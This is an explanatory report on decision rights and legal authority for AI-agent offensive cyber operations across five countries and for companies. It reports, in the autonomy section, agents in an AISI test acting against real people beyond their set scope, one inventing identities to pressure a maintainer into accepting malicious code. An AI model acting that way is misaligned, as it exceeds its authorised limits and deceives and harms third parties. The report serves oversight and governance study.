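# Decision rights and approval thresholds for autonomous offensive cyber operations

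## What it means to authorise an offensive cyber operation

An offensive cyber operation is activity that enters, manipulates or disrupts a computer system without its owner's permission. Armed forces and intelligence services run such operations against foreign states, police forces run them against criminal groups, and criminals run them against targets of almost any kind. They all use much the same techniques. A lawful operation differs from a crime because a law, warrant or consent covers the body running it, and someone in that body with the right to approve it has done so. Authorising an operation means giving that approval for a stated target, set of actions and period.

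Breaking into a well-defended network used to take specialists and a good deal of time, so few organisations could attempt it, and those that could usually had time to ask for approval first. AI agents (AI systems that choose and carry out steps towards a goal using software tools) have removed much of that difficulty. A company or military unit may now be able to enter a system well before anyone has worked out whether it should.

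An operation counts as offensive more because of where it happens than why. The US Department of Defense generally includes any operation outside the networks that the government and its partners protect, even one with a defensive purpose, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Signals Greater Private Role in Offensive Cyber Operations*. By this definition, a company that breaks into an attacker's server to protect its customers is conducting an offensive operation. Such operations were treated with caution before AI agents. More than a decade ago, US joint military doctrine already required national-level approval for them and instructed commanders to weigh foreign policy alongside the expected effects, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Offensive Cyber Operations in US Military Doctrine* (2014).

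### The stages of an operation

An operation starts with finding a target. The operator scans for machines, learns what software they run and, ideally, establishes who owns them. The operator then gains access through a software flaw, a stolen password or a deceived employee. To keep that access, the operator installs a way back in, collects more passwords, acquires administrator rights and moves to other machines. The effect follows, and can be anything from copying a file to wiping a disk. Finally, the operator leaves, removing the tools and closing the way in.

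The attack lifecycle in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a study by the consultancy Booz Allen, divides the middle of this sequence into more stages and ends when the attacker reaches the objective. For anyone approving an operation, leaving deserves its own stage, because another intruder could use a back door that the operator forgets to close.

Agents can now do most of this without help. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models, given only an objective, took over the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber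 range* (2026). However, the models ran without their safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a misconfigured router gave the agents an easier start than AISI had intended. Even so, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre thinks it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

Attackers are already using agents on real networks. The FBI warned in November 2026 about ARTEX, an open-source tool that lets people with little technical skill run several intrusions at once. Some of those intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*. CISA, the US cyber defence agency, says in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) that attackers with these tools use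 the same techniques against the same weaknesses as before, but work faster and target more organisations.

### Surveillance and effects

In August 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that allows vetted companies, under federal control, to run operations against foreign criminal groups. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* contains two definitions useful well beyond that programme.

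A surveillance operation is activity intended mainly to collect information from a system while staying undetected. It includes entering the system without the owner's authorisation, and Lawfare describes it as "in effect, cyber espionage". An effects operation is activity that manipulates, disrupts, denies, degrades or destroys systems, the infrastructure they control, or the information on them.

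These definitions overlap by design, although surveillance is defined by its purpose and effects by their results. Surveillance expressly includes collecting information for later effects operations. It also includes the small manipulations and temporary disruptions an intruder needs to get in, provided that nobody intends physical effects or a loss of usability.

This is why the same access can serve both. An agent with administrator rights on a server can read every file there, and it can also delete them all. Finding the target, getting in and staying in look identical either way. The difference comes with the next command, and a technical record of everything before it would not show which kind of operation it was going to be.

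An approval to gather information must therefore state that it does not permit the operator to cause damage. A human operator who knows the order can stop before going from reading data to deleting it, but an agent may go from one to the other in a fraction of a second. The limit holds only if it is written into the scope of the approval (the systems, actions and period it covers). Preferably, the agent should also be denied the technical means to exceed it.

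### Four grades of autonomy

How much an approval has to spell out depends on how much the agent decides. Four grades are enough for most purposes.

| Grade | Who chooses the target | Who chooses the steps | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person | A person | Everything; a person carries out each step |
| 2 | A person | The agent proposes them | Whether each step goes ahead |
| 3 | A person | The agent | Whether the operation goes ahead |
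| 4 | The agent | The agent | The mission and its outer limits |

Researchers have drawn up several scales of this kind. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) uses five levels and argues that an agent's autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability. A very capable agent can work at Grade 2 if its owners want it to. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) argues that most disputes about human oversight are about whether a person approves each action or sets limits beforehand and supervises, which is roughly the line between Grades 2 and 3. The scale here gives the choice of target its own grade because an offensive operation with the wrong target attacks a third party's computer.

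It is not always obvious which grade an organisation is using. US Army Cyber Command, which assigns agents to operate, defend and attack networks, is closer to Grade 3, although its commander's description sounds like Grade 2. Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank said in October 2026 that all of this work still has a human in the loop, and that the command decides task by task what an agent may do alone, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks*. But the agent teams check in with the human teams daily, and Eubank also said that an agent could finish in two days what took an analytics support officer six months, as reported by Ceder (2026) in *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*. At that pace, an agent does about three months of one officer's work between checks.

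AISI's test on the simulated network was Grade 3, since people set the goal and the agents worked out the rest. The clearest example of Grade 4 is the US Army's plan for agents under its ECHOTRIBBLE programme. Once on a laptop, these agents would find further targets on the same network by themselves and copy themselves across, according to Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026). Operators could set triggers for what and where to attack. It is not publicly known whether a working tool exists.

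Ghanem would let an agent run exploits by itself against an isolated replica, but would require a person's approval, with a separate authorisation for each target, before it touched a live system. By contrast, 39 of the 47 offensive systems in *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) work at the highest level of autonomy on the survey's scale, largely without human approval.

An agent can also move up a grade without anyone deciding that it should. In July 2026, AISI was running a routine cyber challenge with internet access switched on. Agents took action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. One agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt failed, but AISI had set up a Grade 3 exercise, and the agents' actions in those 10 runs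 were Grade 4.

### Four questions

Before any operation there are four things to ask:

1. Can we do it?
2. Does the law allow us to do it?
3. Which office approves it?
4. Who may stop it?

Organisations have long kept these questions separate for their own staff. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Separating Capability from Permission* that an employee may be able to do a task alone and still have to ask first. People often treat the questions as one, however, especially in a small team where the same person seems able to answer them all.

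Suppose a manufacturer's customer records have turned up on a server abroad, and the criminals who run it are threatening to publish them. The agent that the firm's security staff normally use to test their own systems has found a flaw in the server's login page and could break in tonight.

Whether the firm can carry out the operation depends on the result as well as the entry. It can probably get into the server, but it may well be unable to get its data back under control. Deleting the files helps only if no other copy exists, and the staff have no way of knowing that. The server may also hold other victims' data and evidence that the police will want.

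The law does not allow the firm to do this tonight. The firm has rights in the data but not in the server, so it needs the server owner's permission. US anti-hacking statutes generally reserve this sort of action to the government, as Mondaq notes. The August memorandum did not change that for a firm acting by itself. It does not authorise private "hack back", and companies in the programme may act only with express government approval, according to the legal alert *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled Crime*.

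Within a government body that has the legal authority for an offensive cyber operation, a named office must hold the decision right, meaning the recognised entitlement to take that particular decision. In the August programme, that right belongs to officials at the Departments of Justice and Homeland Security. The manufacturer's chief executive has decision rights over the firm's own staff, money and risk, and can decide whether to ask for the government's help. Even the whole board's approval would not extend those rights to authorising the operation.

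Ideally, more people should be able to stop an operation than to start it. If an analyst on the night shift sees the agent opening a hospital's files, the analyst should be able to halt it without first finding the approver. Ghanem argues that the power to halt must also sit outside the AI system, because an attacker who has compromised the model has compromised every check that runs on it. A stop usually means that something the approver relied on was wrong, so the decision to resume should go back to the approver. Stopping also carries risks, because an agent that halts halfway can leave its tools and an unsecured access point on the server.

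### Why the answers come before the incident

The manufacturer is badly placed to work all this out on the night of the incident, partly because it has very little time. Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems, quoted in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), observes that an alert can arrive in seconds while the decision to take a production system offline can take an hour, even though that decision concerns the firm's own system and involves no foreign law or unknown owner. Attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the initial infection, according to research by the security company Elastic cited in MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*.

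The target's identity is also uncertain. The FBI acknowledges in its 2026 cyber strategy that one intrusion may be a crime, an intelligence operation and a national security threat at once. The machine under attack may belong to a bystander. According to Tom's Hardware's *US Army reportedly developing program that would deploy AI agents*, Hyrum Anderson, who runs the AI security firm Abundant, raised the possibility that an adversary has staged its control systems inside an American water utility, which an agent might then take down on its way to the target. The August memorandum deals with part of this uncertainty by having officials presume that a foreign group is independent of any government unless clear intelligence connects the two. This allows a quick decision, but the decision may be wrong, and a mistake could mean an attack on a foreign state's own operatives.

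The people deciding during an incident are also under pressure, because their customers are about to be harmed and they have a tool that might help. They are likely to interpret a doubtful legal position in favour of using it. A rule agreed before the incident gives the security chief something to cite when resisting that pressure.

Finally, an agent can do a lot of damage before people can meet to discuss it. In AISI's July incident, the unauthorised actions began on 25 July, but the first alert came on the 28th because nobody had set up monitoring to watch the test as it ran. Staff had the power to stop the runs and used it quickly, ending every run and isolating the relevant machines within an hour of the alert, but they could not use it until they knew something was wrong.

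An organisation can settle little in advance beyond who decides, within what limits, and who can call a halt. It usually still has to wait for the facts before approving a particular operation. US military practice reflects this. Standing orders cover running the military's own networks and their initial defence, while action in foreign cyberspace needs separate authority for the mission, according to The Lightning Press' *Cyberspace Operations*. CISA similarly advises defenders to name in advance the people who may carry out preapproved containment steps, which are on the defenders' own systems.

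Advance decisions about autonomous cyber operations also become outdated quickly. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber task leading models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk when testing earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

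## Which public officials can lawfully authorise an operation

Each government body needs its own legal authority for an offensive cyber operation. A police officer with a warrant and a soldier with an order may send the same commands to the same server, and both may be acting lawfully, but neither can rely on the other's authority.

### Finding the authority

The search for the lawful approver should start with the body that will carry out the operation, because statutes generally give these powers to particular bodies and not to the government as a whole. It then helps to know whether the operation is for surveillance or effects, and which country the target machine is in. These facts usually narrow the search to one provision, and that provision or one near it identifies the approver.

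Sometimes two provisions seem to cover the same operation. US officials have long classed secret operations abroad as either "traditional military activity" or intelligence collection, and the label affects who must approve an operation beforehand and who must be told afterwards. *A New Framework for Cyber Operations* (Watford, 2024) argues that this approach is outdated because the two activities are so hard to tell apart in cyberspace. The agency's lawyers still have to choose a label, and they should do so before the operation starts.

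Anyone checking who can authorise an operation needs the current text of the law, including the notes. Three different US defence acts have a section 1642 on military cyber operations. The section in the 2015 act created what is now section 394 of title 10. The one in the act for fiscal year 2019 covers operations against four named countries, and the one in the act for fiscal year 2020 covers telling Congress about delegated powers. The U.S. Code's *Authorities concerning military cyber operations* includes the fiscal year 2019 and 2020 provisions only in the notes under section 394.

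### Three routes in the United States

Section 394 directs the Secretary of Defense to prepare for military cyber operations and, "when appropriately authorized to do so", to conduct them. It covers secret operations and operations short of hostilities. It does not specify who gives the authorisation, and under one of its clauses it cannot be read as approval for any specific operation. It comes closest to naming an approver when it defines a clandestine operation as one that the President or the Secretary has authorised. An earlier act, for fiscal year 2012, affirmed that the department may conduct offensive operations "upon direction by the President", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Since 2012, changes in presidential policy have altered how much of that decision the President delegates.

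Section 1642 of the 2019 act allows the National Command Authority (the President and the Secretary of Defense) to authorise the Secretary, acting through the commander of US Cyber Command, to take "appropriate and proportional action in foreign cyberspace". The Authority must first determine that Russia, China, North Korea or Iran is conducting an "active, systematic, and ongoing campaign" of cyber attacks against the US government or people. The Federation of American Scientists' *Congress Urges Cyber Ops Against Russia, Others* reported at the time that Congress wrote the section partly out of impatience with what it called the administration's "passivity".

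Congress has since added two provisions. Under the 2022 provision, the President determines whether any foreign power is conducting a campaign against the government or critical infrastructure, and authorises operations in response. A 2023 provision lets the Secretary conduct operations in cyberspace against Mexican criminal organisations that smuggle drugs, weapons or people across the border. The Secretary must coordinate with other departments and consult the Mexican government "as appropriate".

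Covert action is a separate route to authorisation. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* gives the statutory definition as activity to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad where the government does not intend its role to become apparent. Only the President can approve covert action, by signing a written finding that it supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. A finding cannot authorise a breach of the Constitution or of a US statute.

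The definition of covert action excludes traditional military activities, and section 394 places clandestine military cyber operations within that exclusion. Cyber Command can therefore secretly disable a foreign server with the Secretary's approval, while the CIA would generally need the President's signature to do the same.

Police and federal investigators get authorisation from a judge. Since 2016, Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure has let a magistrate judge issue a warrant to search computers remotely outside the judge's district if someone has used technology to conceal the computers' location. The judge can also do so if the investigation concerns damaged computers in five or more districts, which usually means a botnet (a network of hijacked machines). Officers normally have up to 14 days to carry out the warrant. US anti-hacking law exempts lawfully authorised investigations.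 Rule 41 covers searching, seizing and copying, so it fits a surveillance operation better than an effects operation. Even so, the FBI has used warrants to remove malware from hijacked machines, including routers that the Chinese group Volt Typhoon was using.

### Ministerial approval in Britain, Canada and Switzerland

In Britain, the rules for authorising an operation depend a good deal on whether the agency is seeking information. For acts abroad, the intelligence agencies SIS and GCHQ can use section 7 of the *Intelligence Services Act 1994*. A Secretary of State (a senior government minister) signs the authorisation and doesn't need the agreement of anyone outside the government. People who act within it have no criminal or civil liability in the UK. Before signing, the minister must be satisfied that the acts are necessary for one of the agency's functions and that arrangements exist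 to keep their "nature and likely consequences" reasonable.

A section 7 authorisation lasts six months, and the minister can renew it. In an urgent case, a senior official may sign if the minister has expressly agreed, but that authorisation lapses at the end of the fifth working day after signing. An authorisation can cover a single act, a described class of acts or everything done in the course of a given operation, so one signature can work as a standing authorisation. The 2017 report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which oversees the agencies, also describes section 7 as covering either a specific act or a range of activities.

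The section also covers acts an operator carries out in Britain against equipment believed to be abroad. If the equipment turns out to be in Britain, the authorisation continues to protect the operator until the end of the fifth working day after the agency finds out. This is sensible because intruders often can't tell where a server is until they are inside it.

The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 applies when an agency breaks into equipment to obtain communications or other private information and the operation has a connection with the British Islands. An operator working from Britain is enough of a connection. The agency then needs an equipment interference warrant, which a minister and a judicial commissioner must both approve. The commissioner, a serving or former senior judge, reviews the minister's view that the operation is necessary and proportionate, using the principles a court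 would apply in judicial review. When police forces apply, a chief officer takes the minister's place. The warrant lasts six months. In an urgent case it can take effect before the commissioner has seen it, but the commissioner must decide within three working days, and the warrant ends if the commissioner refuses to approve it.

GCHQ generally needs a judge's agreement to read the files on a foreign server, but may need only a minister's agreement to wipe them. Most effects operations involve some reading first, so GCHQ will often need both.

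Canada has a similar arrangement. The *Communications Security Establishment Act* (2019) lets the country's signals intelligence agency, CSE, run two kinds of cyber operation. Defensive operations protect important Canadian systems, while active operations interfere with foreign targets more generally. The defence minister authorises both, on a written application from the head of CSE. The defence minister must consult the foreign minister before authorising a defensive operation, and can authorise an active one only if the foreign minister has requested it or consented to it. The consent can be oral if written confirmation follows.

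The defence minister must have reasonable grounds to believe that the operation is reasonable and proportionate, and that CSE could not reasonably achieve the objective by other means. The Act's prohibitions are the clearest of the five systems. CSE must not cause death or bodily harm, intentionally or by criminal negligence, or wilfully attempt to obstruct justice or democracy. It may not direct an operation at a Canadian, anyone in Canada or infrastructure in Canada.

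An authorisation for a cyber operation does not permit CSE to collect information. CSE needs a separate authorisation to do that, usually one for foreign intelligence, which becomes valid only once the independent Intelligence Commissioner has approved it. The commissioner does not approve authorisations for cyber operations.

The Act also says the authorisation must include, among other things, the activities or classes of activities, the persons or classes of persons who may carry them out, and an expiry date no more than a year away. The minister must issue it personally. CSE can have an intelligence authorisation extended, but it must apply again for a cyber operation. The Canadian Armed Forces are under different arrangements. A rear admiral testified, according to openparliament.ca, that the government or Cabinet authorises the forces' cyber operations as part of a mission.

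Switzerland requires higher-level approval for disruption than for espionage. Article 37 of the *Federal Act of 25 September 2015 on the Intelligence Service* (2015, in English at droit-bilingue.ch) lets the Federal Intelligence Service break into computers abroad for both purposes. If attackers are using those computers against critical infrastructure in Switzerland, the Federal Council, the seven-member national government, may authorise the service to disrupt, prevent or slow down access to information. The defence minister, after consulting the foreign and justice ministers, may authorise it to enter foreign systems to gather information about events outside Switzerland. Article 37 sets no time limit on either type of operation.

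### Prior approval by a commission in Japan

Japan is the only one of the five whose law generally requires an independent body to approve an effects operation on a foreign server before it starts. Parliament passed two active cyber defence laws in May 2025. The laws allow the police and the Self-Defense Forces to enter a server used in an attack and neutralise it, according to the National Cybersecurity Office's official explanation, *サイバー対処能力強化法及び同整備法について* (2025). This can mean stopping or deleting the attack software, or changing settings to lock the attacker out.

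In Japan, the head of the National Police Agency designates the officers who may carry out an operation. They can act when they detect an actual or suspected attack and there is an urgent need to prevent serious harm to life, body or property. Unless officers have good reason to think the target machine is in Japan, only those from the national agency may act, and they must first consult the foreign minister, who checks whether international law permits the measure. An independent oversight commission must then approve it. The prime minister appoints the commission's chair and four other members with the consent of both houses of parliament.

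The Self-Defense Forces have a higher threshold. The prime minister must order them to act, and can do so only against a highly organised attack from abroad on important computers. The forces' special skills or information must be indispensable, and the National Public Safety Commission, which supervises the police, must have requested or agreed to their help. The bill from Japan's Cabinet Secretariat, *重要電子計算機に対する不正な行為による被害の防止に関する法律の施行に伴う関係法律の整備等に関する法律*, also requires the prime minister to set a period for the measures and end them early if they are no longer needed. Troops act jointly with the police and also need the oversight commission's approval. Military personnel who guard the forces' own computers have similar powers without a separate order from the prime minister.

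Officers may act without the commission's approval if there is no time to get it, for example because an attack that could seriously disrupt an important computer is already under way. They must notify the commission promptly afterwards, and it can recommend changes.

Japan's powers to enter and neutralise servers came into force on 1 October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Pre-emptive cybersecurity laws enforced in Japan amid rising threats*. Hiroko Kondo, a former head of the Sapporo High Court, leads the commission. The government's powers to collect communications data, which should help it find hostile servers, do not start until 23 November 2027, according to Recorded Future's *Japan Adopts Proactive Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026). Until then, the police will have to rely more on infrastructure operators, foreign governments and their own investigations.

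### The five systems compared

The table covers the main routes to authorisation. Where it lists no forbidden outcome for a route, the general law still applies, including the law of armed conflict for military operations.

| Route | Who signs or orders | Whose consent or advice | Independent approval first? | How long it lasts | Forbidden outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: military | President or Secretary of Defense | None in section 394 | No | No fixed period | None listed; section 1642 requires proportional action |
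| US: covert action | President | None | No | No fixed period | Breach of the Constitution or US statutes; influencing US politics or media |
| US: remote search warrant | Magistrate judge | None | Yes, by the judge | Up to 14 days to carry out | Anything outside the warrant |
| UK: 1994 Act, section 7 | Secretary of State | None | No | Six months; about five working days if urgent | None listed; likely consequences must be reasonable |
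| UK: 2016 Act warrant | Secretary of State, or a chief officer for police | Judicial commissioner | Yes, unless urgent | Six months; about five working days if urgent and not renewed | None listed; interference must be proportionate |
| Canada: cyber operation | Defence minister | Foreign minister's request or consent if active; consultation if defensive | No | One year at most | Death or bodily harm; obstructing justice or democracy; targeting Canadians or systems in Canada |
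| Switzerland: disruption | Federal Council | None | No | Not stated in article 37 | None listed; limited to impeding access to information |
| Switzerland: intelligence | Defence minister | Consults foreign and justice ministers | No | Not stated in article 37 | None listed; limited to gathering information |
| Japan: police | Police chief directs designated officers | Consults foreign minister if the machine may be abroad | Yes, unless there is no time | Not stated | Undue interference with legitimate business |
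| Japan: Self-Defense Forces, on the prime minister's order | Prime minister orders; defence minister directs | Public safety commission's request or consent; consults foreign minister if the machine may be abroad | Yes, unless there is no time | Period set by prime minister | Undue interference with legitimate business |

These differences affect which victims a government can help. Suppose the manufacturer whose customer records are on a criminal group's server abroad asks its own government for help. In Britain, GCHQ can act to help prevent or detect serious crime, so a minister could probably authorise an operation to delete the records. In Canada, the two ministers would need a connection with international affairs, defence or security, which one company's stolen data might not provide. The Swiss disruption power would apply only if attackers were also using the server against critical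 infrastructure. Japanese police might be able to disable attack software on the server, but the law is aimed at data used in the attack, which may not include the stolen records.

In the United States, section 1642 would not authorise the operation because the attackers are criminals, not one of the four states it covers. A judge's warrant generally does not cover a machine that investigators know is abroad. The remaining possible sources of authority are the President's wider powers over the military and intelligence agencies, or the programme for companies that began in August 2026.

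None of these approvals makes the operation lawful in the country where the server is. Section 7 removes liability only in the UK. The Canadian Act permits CSE to act despite the law of any foreign state, but a foreign court would not have to accept that. According to Japan's official explanation, if neutralising a foreign server would violate another state's sovereignty, the government expects to rely on doctrines such as necessity. Necessity can excuse a measure if it is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger and does not seriously impair an essential interest of the other state.

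### Ministers, judges and commanders

Ministers approve most of these operations, mainly for accountability. An attack on a foreign server can cause a diplomatic dispute, and someone who answers to parliament should decide whether to take that risk. The Swiss Federal Department of Defence describes the Federal Council as bearing political responsibility for the intelligence service's activities. Accountability is weaker when an operation is secret, because members of parliament can't question a minister about something they have never heard of. They depend on notification and review after the fact.

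However, ministers are seldom experts on computer networks. In 2018 a Canadian official told a parliamentary committee that before ministers can consider an active operation, CSE has to understand the target, what the target is connected to and what the residual effects might be (openparliament.ca). Ministers therefore get most of their information about an operation from the agency that may want to run it. Requiring two ministers to approve is better than requiring one, particularly if the foreign minister has to deal with the consequences, but both belong to the same government and may read the same file. Canada's review agency later called on CSE to explain how its operations comply with international law, CKOM reported. An approver outside the government might have noticed that sort of gap earlier.

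Judges and commissioners are more independent because they don't need the operation to succeed. They are also used to asking whether a measure is necessary and whether a less drastic one would do. However, most have no particular knowledge of malware or foreign policy. Britain deals with this by having the commissioner review the minister's decision instead of making a fresh one. Japan appoints commissioners with relevant expertise and gives them the result of the foreign minister's consultation along with the request. Some critics would have preferred a court. Japan Press Weekly, which is close to the Japanese Communist Party, objects that the police can enter and neutralise servers without a warrant and expects this to increase surveillance of citizens.

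Prior approval by an outsider also takes time, so Britain and Japan both make exceptions for urgent cases. The British exception is better suited to surveillance, because a judge who refuses a warrant after two days can stop collection that is still going on. Japan's commission may hear about an operation only after the police have deleted the software, and can then only make recommendations. The exception may also become the usual route, because attackers with agents work so fast that the police will often be able to argue truthfully that they had no time to seek approval.

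Commanders can act fastest and usually understand the operation best, because they can see when a target has moved or a tool is behaving oddly. But a commander whose job is to disrupt an enemy is poorly placed to judge whether the disruption is worth a dispute with a neutral country, and answers mainly to superiors who share the same mission. No commander in the five systems has an original statutory right to approve an offensive operation abroad. Section 1642 names the commander of Cyber Command, but as the officer through whom the Secretary acts. Any wider decision right has to be delegated.

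It probably makes sense for ministers, independent bodies and commanders to make different decisions. A minister can decide whether the objective justifies the political risk, an independent body can check legality and proportionality, and a commander can choose when to start and stop the operation. Japan's system comes closest to this. In Britain and Canada, the independent check applies mainly to collecting information, largely because their laws developed to protect the privacy of people at home. More destructive operations therefore get a weaker outside check, even though a hospital that shares a server with a criminal group has at least as much interest in whether an agent deletes its files as in whether it reads them.

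### Autonomous action

None of the provisions described here deals with an AI system that chooses its own steps or targets. The closest is in Japan's law on communications data, which requires the government to filter the collected data automatically, without a person seeing it, and to erase immediately whatever is not relevant to an attack. This requirement is meant to protect privacy and does not govern what software may do inside someone else's server.

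This silence does not amount to a ban. A government lawyer could reasonably treat an agent as a tool and the people who run it as the ones carrying out the operation. But the older wording is sometimes hard to apply to agents. A Canadian authorisation has to specify the persons or classes of persons who may act, and an agent is not a person, so the authorisation should identify the operators responsible for it. Japan's police power belongs to officers whom their chief has judged to have the necessary knowledge and ability, and they must act under a superior's direction. An agent running overnight with nobody watching would be hard to reconcile with those conditions.

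Whether an authorisation covers an agent also depends on how the target is chosen. A British section 7 authorisation for a class of acts might cover a Grade 3 agent, which works out its own steps against a target chosen by people. It might even cover a Grade 4 agent, which also chooses the target, if the minister described the class broadly enough. The minister would still have to be satisfied that arrangements existed to keep the likely consequences reasonable, which is difficult when nobody knows which machines the agent will enter. In Japan, the duty to consult the foreign minister and obtain the commission's approval probably arises again whenever an agent moves to a machine outside the original request. The agent would then have to stop and wait, unless the officers in charge could show there was no time to ask.

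## What a company can authorise on its own

A company can authorise entry into a computer it controls, or into someone else's computer with that person's consent. Any other entry requires authority from a government. Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, access is unauthorised if the person gaining it is not entitled to control access to the program or data and does not have the consent of someone who is.

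Control can matter more than ownership. A firm that leases its laptops usually decides who may use them, so it can let a tester break into them.

### Access "without authorization"

The main US anti-hacking statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), 18 U.S.C. § 1030. It prohibits intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization", or exceeding the access one has, and thereby obtaining information. It also prohibits intentionally damaging a computer by sending it a program or command. The Act protects almost every computer connected to the internet, including computers abroad if their use affects US commerce or communication.

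A first offence of obtaining information carries up to a year in prison, or up to five years if, for example, the offender acted for commercial advantage. Intentional damage can carry up to ten years if it causes at least $5,000 in losses or certain other harms. Victims can also sue under similar conditions.

The Act does not define "authorization", so the courts have had to interpret it. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, agreed to look up a licence plate in a police database for about $5,000. The offer was part of an FBI sting. He logged in with his valid password, but his department allowed searches only for police work. A jury convicted him under the CFAA, and he received an 18-month sentence.

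The Supreme Court reversed Van Buren's conviction by six votes to three. It held that people exceed their authorised access when they obtain information from a part of the computer that is off limits to them, such as a particular folder. They do not exceed it by having a bad reason for obtaining information they are allowed to see. The majority called this a "gates-up-or-down" test, and pointed out that the government's broader reading would make it a crime to read the news on a work computer against the employer's rules. Justice Thomas, dissenting, compared Van Buren to a valet who may park a customer's car but may not take it for a joyride.

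In a footnote, the Supreme Court left open whether only a technical barrier can make access unauthorised under federal computer crime law, or whether a contract or policy can too. Suppose a company's contract forbids a tester to open the payroll folder, but the tester's password works there. Opening the folder would breach the contract but might not be a federal crime, so the company should also block the password from opening that folder.

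The courts have only just begun to consider agents. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc.* (2026), Amazon objected to a web browser whose AI assistant shops on Amazon's site for users. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, found that Amazon was unlikely to win under the CFAA because the Act punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or an organisation. The court treated the assistant as a tool, however advanced, and the user as the one who accesses Amazon.

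By that reasoning, a company that sends an agent into an attacker's server has accessed the server itself and can't blame the agent. However, the ruling depended heavily on the browser's design, in which the user's own computer contacted Amazon and the servers of the browser's developer, Perplexity, never did. *Tool or Intruder* (2026), from the law firm Ropes & Gray, lists agents that contact other people's systems directly, or act with more autonomy, among the open questions. Another law firm, ZwillGen, points out that the court also did not decide whether the access was authorised. A case in which an agent left a test without anyone intending it to would be even harder.

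### Why a victim can't hack back

The manufacturer's plan to break into the server that holds its stolen customer records fails the CFAA's test. Getting in through the flaw in the login page would be access without any permission. Deleting the records would probably count as damage, because the Act defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data and has no exception for stolen data. The Act's exemption for law enforcement and intelligence agencies doesn't extend to victims.

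The Congressional Research Service's *Cybercrime and the Law* likewise says that the provisions against hacking appear to make hacking back a crime. Some members of Congress have tried to change this. Supporters of the change argue that hacking is now so common and harmful that victims need to be able to defend themselves. They can also point out that private companies hold most of the world's online infrastructure, as the law firm Cooley does in *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026).

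The best argument against hacking back is the risk to bystanders. Many attacks come from hijacked machines, according to the Department of Justice's *Best Practices for Victim Response and Reporting of Cyber Incidents* (2015). AI agents don't make it much easier to establish who owns a server. The department also warns that hacking back is probably illegal under US law and some foreign laws, whatever the motive.

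The manufacturer has lawful options. It can report the theft to the police, who may have legal powers and foreign contacts that it lacks. The Department of Justice also suggests contacting the administrator of the network where the stolen data is, which may stop the attack or help to recover the data. If the criminals are renting the server from an ordinary hosting company, that company can often shut it down under its terms of service, so contacting it is usually more useful than arguing about self-defence.

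### Court-ordered takedowns

A company can also ask a judge for a court order. Microsoft has done this regularly since 2010, when it obtained one against Waledac, a spam botnet. The CFAA lets victims sue for an injunction as well as for money, and Microsoft usually adds trademark claims because criminals often imitate its products.

Microsoft's lawyers typically begin by suing the unknown operators as "John Does". They ask the judge for a temporary restraining order without notifying the operators, who would otherwise move their infrastructure. The order requires the companies that manage the relevant domain names to disable them or transfer them to Microsoft. Infected computers that try to contact the operators then reach Microsoft's servers instead, which helps Microsoft identify the victims. In a US federal court, an order made without notice generally lasts up to 14 days unless the judge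 extends it, and Microsoft must then justify a longer injunction.

In May 2025, Microsoft used an order from a federal court in Georgia to seize or block about 2,300 domains behind Lumma Stealer, a program that steals passwords. Microsoft could do this without breaking into anything because the registries already controlled the domain names and the court could order the registries to act.

Taking over a domain through a court order is much slower than using an agent. It is also less useful when the domain is managed from a country whose courts won't cooperate, and it doesn't retrieve stolen data. A judge's involvement doesn't prevent every mistake either, particularly when the judge has heard only one side. In 2014 Microsoft took control of more than 20 domains belonging to No-IP, a legitimate service that criminals were abusing. Many of No-IP's lawful customers lost their connections, and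 Microsoft returned the domains within days.

### Authorising a penetration test

A penetration test is an attempt to break into a system with its owner's permission. The tester uses the same techniques as an attacker, so the written consent should be clear enough on its own to convince a police officer that the test is authorised.

The company should start by listing every system it wants to test and finding out who controls each one. The manufacturer's list might look like this:

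| System | Who controls access | Whose consent the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| File server in the factory | The manufacturer | The manufacturer's |
| Online shop on rented cloud servers | The manufacturer controls the shop; the cloud provider controls the underlying machines | The manufacturer's, within the provider's rules for testing |
| Payroll service | The payroll company | The payroll company's |
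| Machine tools with a remote maintenance link | The manufacturer controls the tools; their maker controls its end of the link | Both companies', if the test includes the link |
| Employees' own phones | Each employee | Each employee's |
| Entrance hall of a leased office | The landlord | The landlord's, for a test of physical security |

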